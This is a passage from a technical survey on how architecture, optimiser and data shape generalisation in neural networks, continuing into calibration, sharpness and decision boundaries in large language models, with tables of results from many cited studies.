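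Their theorem also allows for wrong labels, but the limit on the error is then about W times the share of wrong labels. For a network 1,000 units wide, this limit is informative only if fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

### Which components create the preference

Not all neural networks tend to compute simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave networks random weights, computed their outputs on a regular grid of inputs and decomposed those outputs into waves. They measured complexity as the average frequency, weighted by the strength of each wave, so a function made of equal parts of frequencies 1 and 3 has a complexity of 2. Two other measures, based on polynomials and on compression, gave similar results.

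| Effect on complexity | Components |
|---|---|
| Lower | ReLU and similar units, small weights, skip connections, layer normalisation (which rescales a layer's values to a standard average and spread) |
| None | Width, size of the bias terms |
| Higher | Tanh, sine and Gaussian units, large weights, greater depth, multiplication of internal values, as in attention |

ReLU networks stayed simple at every depth and weight size. A ReLU unit has a single bend however large its weights are, whereas a sine unit completes more cycles as its weights grow. The researchers also built a network with no preference for any frequency. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless.

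The preference carries over to trained networks. Teney and colleagues trained networks to classify lists of whole numbers by the remainder when their sum is divided by 10, 7 or 4. With a smaller divisor, the answer alternates faster as the sum increases. A ReLU network could fit the training data for all three divisors, but generalised only with a divisor of 10. Some networks with other units learned all three rules after the researchers tuned a constant that multiplied the units' inputs. Smaller divisors needed a larger constant.

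Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, took this further by learning the shape of the units. An inner loop trains a network with fixed units, and an outer loop adjusts their shape to improve accuracy on held-out data. For image classification, starting from ReLU, the learned units were close to GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU already in wide use, and accuracy hardly changed. On 16 tables of mixed data, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, but networks with learned units did about as well as the trees. The best version applied a separate learned function to each column before the network, which gave sharp boundaries parallel to the axes, like those of a decision tree.

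In another test, the researchers used images like Pinto and colleagues', in which a handwritten digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph each identify the class. A ReLU network used only the digit, so its accuracy was at chance when only the photograph was informative. Learned activation functions could make the network rely more on the photograph, but with enough training it again depended mainly on the digit. The optimiser was the same throughout, so gradient descent alone does not explain the preference for the digit. Simpler functions did not always generalise better in these experiments, as the best level of complexity varied from one tabular dataset to another. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) also learns fixed activation functions to improve generalisation, and examines whether transformers' preferences suit different tasks equally well.

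### Gradient descent may select the better solutions

Valle Pérez and colleagues' error limit assumes that SGD picks almost uniformly among the networks that fit the training data. But gradient descent has biases, such as the pull towards large margins described by the maximum-margin theorems, and random batches may add another. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks trained with batches of 32 examples were 2.25 points more accurate on test data than networks trained with batches of 2,048, although all fitted their training data perfectly. But the same optimiser can train every architecture, so its biases explain differences between architectures only if they affect those architectures differently.

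In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) fitted networks without gradient descent by drawing random weights until the network classified every training image correctly, a procedure they call Guess and Check. Among networks with similar loss, after normalising for the size of the weights, the guessed networks were about as accurate on new images as those trained with SGD. They concluded that the optimiser's contribution to generalisation is secondary.

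Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to the starting weights. For each method, they collected 2,000 small convolutional networks that correctly classified 16 handwritten zeros and sevens. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy and Guess and Check reached 82.8%. Weights this large produce large logits, so training almost stops once a network fits its data. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and Check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of these ReLU networks changes none of their predictions.

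Guessing between two digits gives 50% accuracy, so random networks that fit 16 images achieve most of SGD's improvement over chance. SGD adds another 13 points. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from random networks that already fitted the images, test accuracy rose in almost every case, so SGD doesn't sample uniformly from the networks that fit.

They then changed the size of the networks, using at most 32 training images:

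| Change | Networks found by guessing | Networks trained with SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Wider | Accuracy mostly unchanged, margins slightly larger | Accuracy higher, margins much larger |
| Deeper | Accuracy lower, margins smaller | Accuracy the same or lower, margins smaller |

Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. The narrowest network generalised well when they trained it on 400 images, so good weights existed for it, but SGD did not find them with fewer images. They attribute the harm from depth to the architecture, but do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well with more data.

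Guessing becomes impractical with larger training sets. Yang and colleagues used a method from molecular physics to estimate how many networks have each level of accuracy, and in many cases found that typical networks that fit the training data did about as well as trained ones. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the two results disagreed because of the amount of data. They studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, using a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and favours combinations of training and test accuracy that it has rarely visited. They estimated how many networks have each combination from the size of the correction needed to visit all combinations equally often.

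The table gives test accuracy for their basic network. "Typical" is the most common accuracy among networks that fit the training data perfectly, and "trained" is the accuracy after gradient-based training that uses the full training set at every step.

| Training images | MNIST, typical | MNIST, trained | Fashion-MNIST, typical | Fashion-MNIST, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
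| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

As the training set grew, the advantage of training shrank from 30 points to 13.5 on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. On MNIST, that conclusion depends on how the advantage is measured, because the typical network made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

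Training on the full set also beat training on small random batches in 16 of the 18 combinations of network, data set and training set size, so the optimiser's advantage in these small networks does not come from the randomness of the batches. Wider networks had slightly higher typical accuracy in five of six comparisons, unlike in Peleg and Hein's experiments. Networks with two-valued weights may behave differently from ordinary ones.

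### Convolutions match the structure of images

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of an image. Bachmann and colleagues illustrate this with a 2 × 2 filter on an image of 2 × 3 pixels. A fully connected layer from the six pixels to two outputs has 12 separate weights. The convolution connects each output to only four neighbouring pixels (locality) and uses the same four weights for both outputs (weight sharing). A wide enough fully connected network could learn the same pattern, with zeros for the missing connections and repeated weights for the rest, so the advantage of convolutions must come from which weights training finds.

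In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) explain why a fully connected network does not find this structure easily. If each image is treated as a point in d-dimensional space, rotating all the training and test points together mixes the pixels and makes the images unrecognisable. But if the starting weights come from a Gaussian distribution, which is the same in every direction, SGD on a fully connected network is just as likely to produce any given set of predictions for the rotated images as for the originals. The network therefore gains nothing from the original arrangement of the pixels.

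Suppose each input is a list of 1,000 numbers, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1. The label is the sign of that number. After 500 training examples, at least half the positions have been zero in every example. An input with its non-zero number in one of those positions is at right angles to every training example, whether the number is +1 or −1. The fully connected network therefore has no basis for distinguishing the two signs, so it is wrong half the time on these inputs and at least 25% of the time overall. A convolutional network that applies one shared weight to every position and adds up the results can learn the rule from a single example.

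Li and colleagues prove a larger separation for the task of classifying whether the first or second half of an input's d numbers has the larger sum of squares. Fully connected networks need a number of examples proportional to d², while a convolutional network can learn the task from a constant number, regardless of d. For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, d² is about 9.4 million. In their experiments on a similar task, comparing the overall strength of two colour channels, convolutional networks did better on both random noise and CIFAR-10 images. The proof covers SGD with momentum and weight decay, but not Adam, whose steps depend on the choice of axes. For Adam, they prove a smaller separation, proportional to d.

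These proofs concern artificial tasks and do not show how large the advantage is on photographs. Bachmann and colleagues tested whether more data can make up for it by pretraining fully connected networks on about 12 million labelled images:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, no pretraining | 75.4% | 31.7% |
| Fully connected, pretrained | 94.2% | 43.3% |
| The same, averaging predictions over 100 crops of each test image | 95.5% | 51.5% |
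| ResNet-18, no pretraining | 93.2% | 69.7% |

The fully connected network caught up on CIFAR-10, but only by using far more images than the ResNet. It remained well behind on ImageNet, where its input images were also reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Randomly altering the images during pretraining was essential. After pretraining, a smaller network reached 91.5% on CIFAR-10 with these alterations but only 69.9% without them. Flipping and cropping teach the network that a shifted object is still the same object, which is largely built into a convolutional network. Some of the structure that the fully connected network lacked therefore came from the researchers' choice of alterations, not from the additional images.

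### Hard constraints and soft preferences

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* describes a middle way between building structure into a network and leaving it out, in which a flexible model can represent any solution but is biased towards some of them. Its example is a degree-15 polynomial with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x. The penalty keeps the higher terms near zero when the data lie on a straight line, but the model can still use them when the data are complicated. This polynomial matched or beat both an ordinary degree-15 polynomial and a degree-2 one on three target curves, with small and large data sets.

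Architectures can also impose either a hard constraint, as convolutional networks do, or a weaker preference that data can override, as vision transformers do. Trained transformers can still respond more consistently to shifted images than convolutional networks do, because the way convolutional networks reduce image resolution breaks their built-in symmetry.

The paper supports its argument with an old theorem that does not penalise a model for being able to fit noise. Suppose one fixes a coding scheme for functions before seeing the data, and the trained network's function takes C bits to write down. With probability at least 1 − δ,

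error on new data ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, a function of 1,000 bits has an error at most 8 percentage points above its training error, and one of 10,000 bits at most 26 points. The bound does not depend on the number of weights, so a huge network gets a good guarantee if its function compresses well. But the theorem holds for any coding scheme, including one that gives short codes to complicated functions. The guarantee is good only when the scheme gives a short code to a function that fits the data, so simplicity helps only where simple functions fit the data, as Teney and colleagues' results for tables also suggest.

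### Some designs make the loss landscape easier

Skip connections allow very deep networks to train well. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2018) plotted the loss around trained networks along random directions scaled to the size of the weights. The loss around deep networks was chaotic, with many steep hills, when they had no skip connections, and looked like a smooth bowl when they did. On CIFAR-10, a 56-layer network had a test error of about 13% without skip connections and about 6% with them. In a 20-layer network, the difference was less than one percentage point.

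*When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* (2021) applies the idea to transformers. Transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet reached sharper regions of the loss landscape than ResNets did. Training with SAM, which steers towards flat regions, raised the accuracy of one transformer by 5.3 percentage points and that of an MLP-Mixer by 11 points. With SAM, the transformers were more accurate than ResNets of similar size.

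A network that is hard to train can have a high test error simply because it fits its training data badly, so an easier landscape does not necessarily mean better generalisation. Sharpness is also an unreliable predictor of test error, and SAM did not improve the small transformer that Somepalli and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. *Neural Redshift* found that skip connections also make untrained networks compute simpler functions. Li, Xu and colleagues' comparison cannot separate this effect from that of the smoother landscape.

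### With enough data, the architecture may matter less

In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) tested whether transformers overtake convolutional networks when both have enough data, as many researchers believed. They pretrained NFNets, a family of purely convolutional networks, on about 4 billion labelled images, trained them further on ImageNet and compared them with published transformers. Compute is given in thousands of core hours on TPU-v4, a Google AI chip, and Smith and colleagues estimated the transformers' figures.

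| Network | Type | Pretraining compute | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110 | 90.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280 | 90.45% |

Without extra data, the best NFNet had reached 86.8%. During pretraining, the loss on held-out images fell along a straight line against compute on a log-log plot. Smith and colleagues conclude that compute and data matter most for any "sensibly designed model", meaning one that is expressive enough and passes gradients stably through its layers.

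The argument depends heavily on that condition. Bachmann and colleagues' fully connected networks had skip connections and normalisation, so they arguably satisfy it, but they were still far behind on ImageNet after 12 million images. Either they need much more data or a sensible design includes something beyond those two features. The transformers in the table used a slightly different collection of 3 billion images and different training recipes, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

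Design choices other than convolution or attention also matter. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, the convolutional network that rivals Swin, by combining design choices that researchers had mostly studied separately. Comparing one convolutional network with one transformer therefore cannot show that convolution or attention caused the difference between them.

### Telling the explanations apart

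The explanations make different predictions about the decision surface, which researchers have tested to varying degrees.

| Source of the advantage | Prediction about the decision surface | Relevant finding |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences of the untrained network | A different type of unit gives a different boundary, even with the same optimiser | Learned units gave sharp boundaries parallel to the axes on tables |
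| Optimiser | Trained networks keep the boundary further from the data than random networks that also fit | SGD gave larger margins than guessing, especially in wide networks |
| Match with the data | Changes that preserve an object's class, such as shifts, rarely cross the boundary | Trained transformers can match convolutional networks in handling shifts |
| Easier loss landscape | Networks that train equally well have similar regions with or without skip connections | VGG-19, which has none, had regions much like those of ResNet-18 |
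| Data and recipe | Differently pretrained networks of one design can differ more than networks of different designs | Two transformers differed more in their local response than a transformer and a ResNet |

None of these findings is conclusive on its own. For example, the two transformers in the last row also differed in size, and VGG-19 was less accurate than ResNet-18.

Experiments that change one component at a time are more informative. Teney and colleagues repeated Chiang and colleagues' guessing experiment with squared error instead of cross-entropy, and the guessed networks still generalised. Guessed networks with the architecture that has no bias towards simple functions did not. The accuracy of guessed networks therefore comes from the architecture, not the loss. By contrast, width did not change the complexity of untrained networks, but it improved those trained with SGD, so at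 least part of its benefit comes from the optimiser.

The optimiser's effect can also depend on the architecture. Bachmann and colleagues found that large batches made fully connected networks more accurate, whereas researchers have spent years trying to stop large batches from harming convolutional ones. The optimiser alone cannot explain this reversal.

Otherwise, most of the explanations are compatible. According to *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), a study of image generators, the architecture determines which functions are available and the optimiser selects one of them. The study used only one architecture, on the grounds that controlled comparisons between architectures are "delicate". With more data, fewer functions fit, so any preference for some functions over others has less effect. This would explain why built-in structure matters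 so much on CIFAR-10 and so little between networks pretrained on billions of images.

Researchers disagree about how much gradient descent contributes to generalisation. It does more than sample at random from the networks that fit the training data, at least on the small training sets where researchers could test this directly. For large networks with ordinary weights, nobody can yet count the other networks that would fit, so the same test isn't possible yet.

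## Do these findings carry over to large language models?

A large language model is a neural network, usually a transformer, that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers first pretrain it on huge amounts of text, then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples so that it follows instructions or solves particular tasks. Base models, which have only been pretrained, are better calibrated when predicting the next piece of text than image classifiers typically are on new images, but fine-tuning often makes them overconfident. Researchers have measured the sharpness of language models only a few times, with conflicting results, and have hardly measured their decision boundaries.

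### What changes when the classes are tokens

A language model's classes are tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model computes one logit per token at each position in a text, so confidence and logit margin keep their meaning for a single token. A whole response is a sequence of tokens. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats every possible response as a class and defines the decision boundary as the set of prompts for which the two most probable responses tie. The 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and handles sequences of up to 32,768 tokens, which allows about 10^169,790 different responses.

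They therefore sample responses and compute the "decision potential", the squared difference between the log-probabilities of the top two. It corresponds to the logit margin rather than the input margin, because it measures a difference in scores. The estimates are rough. With 10,000 samples per prompt, the error was below 64 about 90% of the time. An error of 64 could make an exact tie look like a log-probability gap of 8, with one response about 3,000 times as probable as the other.

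Input margins are harder to carry over because text is discrete. The smallest change to a prompt replaces, adds or removes one token, and adding "not" can reverse the meaning. One substitute is to count the fewest word edits needed to change the prediction. Another is to measure distance between the model's internal vectors and the decision boundary. The last layer is linear, so the boundary between two tokens is flat in the space of that layer's input vectors. A vector's distance from the boundary is the difference between the two tokens' logits divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors.

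Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, uses this picture to predict that the share of vectors within a given distance of a boundary grows in proportion to that distance. Six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights roughly followed this rule. The result concerns fully trained models, and a flat boundary between internal vectors can still correspond to a convoluted one between prompts. No published study appears to have tracked how far texts lie from the boundary during pretraining, as Mickisch and colleagues did for images, or to have compared the decision regions of separately pretrained language models.

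Language models also rarely fit their training data perfectly. If a phrase continues with one particular word 40% of the time, the average cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives that word a probability of 0.4. Raising the probability to 0.9 roughly doubles the loss, from 0.67 to 1.42, if all other continuations are counted as one alternative. Training therefore stops raising the model's confidence at 0.4, unless the model memorises how each occurrence continued. Memorising everything is impossible when there is far more text than weights. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on 50 to 1,000 tokens per weight, whereas the small Inception network that fitted random labels had 33 weights per image. The theorems about margins after a perfect fit do not apply to such training.

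Finally, users often want a language model to do well on a new kind of task. The generalisation gap does not measure this, because it compares performance on training data with performance on new data from the same source.

### Confidence during pretraining

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, studied Pythia, a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Its developers published copies of the weights, called checkpoints, from many stages of pretraining. Zhu and colleagues tested how well confidence matched accuracy on three tasks:

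- **Next token in ordinary text:** Accuracy and ECE both improved very early in training. Accuracy then kept rising while ECE stayed low, below 0.1 for every model size.
- **First token of a name in Wikipedia text:** Accuracy was almost zero in the first thousand steps. Both accuracy and calibration then improved, and larger models did better on both.
- **Multiple-choice questions:** Accuracy stayed barely above chance, but ECE fell as models grew and for most of training. It rose again at the last checkpoint, which may be a sign of overfitting.

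The first result differs from the usual pattern in image classifiers, where test ECE falls and then rises. This fits Carrell and colleagues' finding that test ECE stays low when every epoch uses fresh images, since pretraining also uses mostly fresh data. A model that only guesses can still be well calibrated, and the larger models' confidence did move towards a lower, narrower range, so the multiple-choice result is less impressive than it sounds.

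Larger language models also tend to be better calibrated, whereas Guo and colleagues found the opposite for image classifiers. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) reported the trend in language models for question answering and suggested that these models, unlike a ResNet on CIFAR-100, are not limited by the amount of data. But in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), larger models had slightly higher ECE on familiar kinds of data, though lower ECE on unfamiliar ones. *LitCab* (2023) found that larger models were better calibrated on short answers but not reliably on long ones, and that GPT2-XL, a small model, had a lower ECE than LLaMA-30B.

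Newer checkpoints allow a stricter test of what confidence reflects. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) put trivia questions to successive checkpoints of three open models. They measured confidence as the total probability of the model's preferred answer across its different wordings. The middle two columns below give the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, where guessing would score 0.5. The last column covers only questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another did not, and gives how often the correct checkpoint was more confident. It gives equal weight to questions the model learned to answer correctly and questions it stopped answering correctly.

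| Model | Own confidence, all questions | Confidence copied from an earlier checkpoint, all questions | Correct checkpoint more confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.884 | 0.832 | about 65% |
| Marin 8B | 0.897 | 0.829 | about 63% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.903 | 0.846 | about 68% |

Confidence copied from an earlier checkpoint did almost as well, although it contains no information about the later one. Much of a model's apparent ability to separate right answers from wrong ones therefore comes from some questions being easier at every stage. Confidence only loosely follows changes in what the model can answer. Wang and colleagues computed ECE separately for each later checkpoint but report only the average, so their results do not show whether ECE rose or fell as these models trained.

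Good calibration on the next token also does not guarantee good calibration over a long text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared a model's entropy, which is the average negative log-probability per token on text it generates, with its loss, which is the same average on text that people wrote. The two should be equal if the model is well calibrated. In base models with up to 72 billion weights, entropy started near the loss and rose as the text grew longer, while the loss stayed level or fell slightly. The models thus became underconfident when continuing their own output.

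Cao and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which generating a token that appeared only once in the training data derails everything after it. The chance of generating such a token falls as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training tokens and α measures how quickly token frequencies drop from common to rare. For ordinary text α is close to 1, so more data barely helps, while for code α is about 1.5, so the chance falls as m^(−1/3). Real models roughly matched this pattern. In the newer model families, a model ten times as large had about 26% less error on text and 55% less on code.

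### What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do to confidence

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained model on examples of instructions and good responses. When Zhu and colleagues instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B, its calibration generally got worse, and more so with each pass through the examples. It worsened more with examples generated by another language model than with more varied ones written by volunteers. It worsened less with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of extra ones. Repeated passes over a small data set resemble the training of image classifiers, which may be why overconfidence returns. Cao and colleagues found a similar shift in long texts, where instruction tuning lowered entropy and raised the loss on human-written text. In the largest models, entropy ended up too low.

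The evidence on preference training is mixed. Zhu and colleagues trained a reward model, a network that scores responses, on ranked examples, and found that reinforcement learning with it did little further harm. However, they used LoRA for this step, and LoRA itself limits the damage. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that preference training made a range of models overconfident on multiple-choice questions, and attributes this to the training's tendency to favour some responses too strongly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes another possible cause: reward models often score confident responses higher whether or not they are correct.

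Preference training may also change the decision boundary. Liang and colleagues found that the decision potential on harmful requests was lower and more even after alignment training. They conclude that alignment removes confident harmful responses. But a low potential means only that the top two responses are almost equally probable, and both could be wordings of the same refusal. Their "smoother" surface is a plot of score differences between prompts, so it does not show that the boundary bends less.

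Newer reasoning models are also trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, typically with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) argues that this reward harms calibration because it does not penalise guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.1, while admitting uncertainty gets 0. One remedy is to have the model state its confidence and penalise the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model that is right 60% of the time then has an average penalty of 0.24 if it states 0.6, and 0.40 if it states 1. The paper reports that training with a calibration reward of this kind improved calibration while keeping accuracy high.

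Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found that ordinary training of this kind made models too confident in wrong answers. They argue that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict, and their method, DCPO, separates the two goals. However, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence often clusters at a few values even after such training, and that DCPO had an ECE of 29.05% in one test. Teaching models to use the confidence scale before reinforcement learning reduced this error and, on mathematical tasks, raised the rank correlation between DCPO's confidence and its accuracy from 0.619 to 0.976.

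The confidence a model states in words can differ from the probability it gives a token. For leading commercial models, outside researchers often have to rely on stated confidence, because the companies tend to withhold or restrict access to token probabilities. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025, to estimate their chances of success on 100 difficult programming tasks. They solved 23% to 44% of tasks like these. On failed attempts, 62% of the estimates were 0.7 or higher, while on successful ones only 11% were below 0.3. These models have since been replaced, so the figures may not describe current ones.

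### Sharpness during pretraining

In small image classifiers, sharpness usually starts low and rises towards the edge of stability. But in language models with 93 and 170 million weights, Zhou and colleagues found that sharpness started very low, jumped after the first update, then fell steeply early in training. Large steps are unstable while sharpness is high, which explains why developers begin with small ones. When the researchers reached the full step size after only 16 updates, the loss spiked and then stalled.

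Later in training, the batch size determined how flat the solution was. Small batches led to wide, flat regions and large batches to deeper, sharper ones. Zhou and colleagues explain this with a model in which training settles in the region with the lowest value of

F = L + (τ/2) · ln det H

Here L is the loss at the bottom of the region, det H is the product of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and τ is the noise in training, which is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. Suppose a sharp region has L = 2.0 and ln det H = 10, while a flat one has L = 2.1 and ln det H = 0. With τ = 0.01, F is 2.05 for the sharp region and 2.10 for the flat one, so training favours the sharp region. With τ = 0.1, the values are 2.5 and 2.1, so training favours the flat region. The derivation assumes infinitely small steps and a particular form of noise.

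After the same number of steps, the flatter models had higher loss on new text. This does not show that flatness is harmful, because the models with the largest batches had trained on 16 times as many tokens as those with the smallest. For the same amount of text, small batches reduced the loss faster. Similarly, training Fan and colleagues' image classifiers on more data gave sharper solutions that generalised better.

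In *Landscaper*, Chen, Hadler and colleagues (2026) found a phase in which the loss landscape became both sharper and simpler. They examined checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of language models trained identically except for the random seed. BERT models fill in missing words instead of generating text. For each checkpoint, they computed the loss on a grid along the two directions of highest curvature. Their measure, SMAD, is the average depth of the valleys on this grid, with more weight given to large valleys. The depth of a valley is measured from its bottom to the pass that leads out of it. A low SMAD means that the grid has few separate deep valleys. The table shows one of the five models.

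| Measure | Step 20,000 | Step 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 5.53 | 24.11 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 534 | 5,413 |
| SMAD | 0.107 | 0.065 |

The rise in sharpness need not contradict Zhou and colleagues, whose models became flatter much earlier in training and differed in design. Both studies also used raw curvature, which can change when the weights are rescaled even if the model's outputs stay the same. The table covers one model and one interval, and a two-dimensional slice can hide paths between valleys. Chen and colleagues did not test whether SMAD predicts how well a language model performs. Among six networks that predict the outcomes of chemical reactions, SMAD ranked errors on unfamiliar data well, with a correlation of 0.93, but six networks are too few to be conclusive.

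### Does sharpness predict performance after fine-tuning?

The clearest test so far is Andriushchenko and colleagues' comparison of 50 fine-tuned BERT models, which found no useful link.

*TuneAhead* (2026) reports a more positive result. It tries to predict the result of fine-tuning from a short trial run, partly by measuring how much the loss rises when random noise is added to the weights. The paper reports that this rise separates data sets that lead to good generalisation from those that the model overfits. The measure may therefore partly reflect differences between data sets, so this finding does not show that a flatter solution is better on the same data. The method also adds noise of the same size to every weight, so the rise in loss depends on the size of the weights.

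*Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) says that researchers had barely discussed whether sharpness correlates with generalisation for LoRA. No one appears to have repeated Jiang and colleagues' ranking test on large language models, using many fine-tuned versions that differ in one setting at a time.

There is even less evidence on smoothness in input space. The closest study is Gamba and colleagues' work on translation transformers, in which the slope of the loss tracked test error across model sizes. Those models showed double descent, which language models generally do not, so the link may not carry over.
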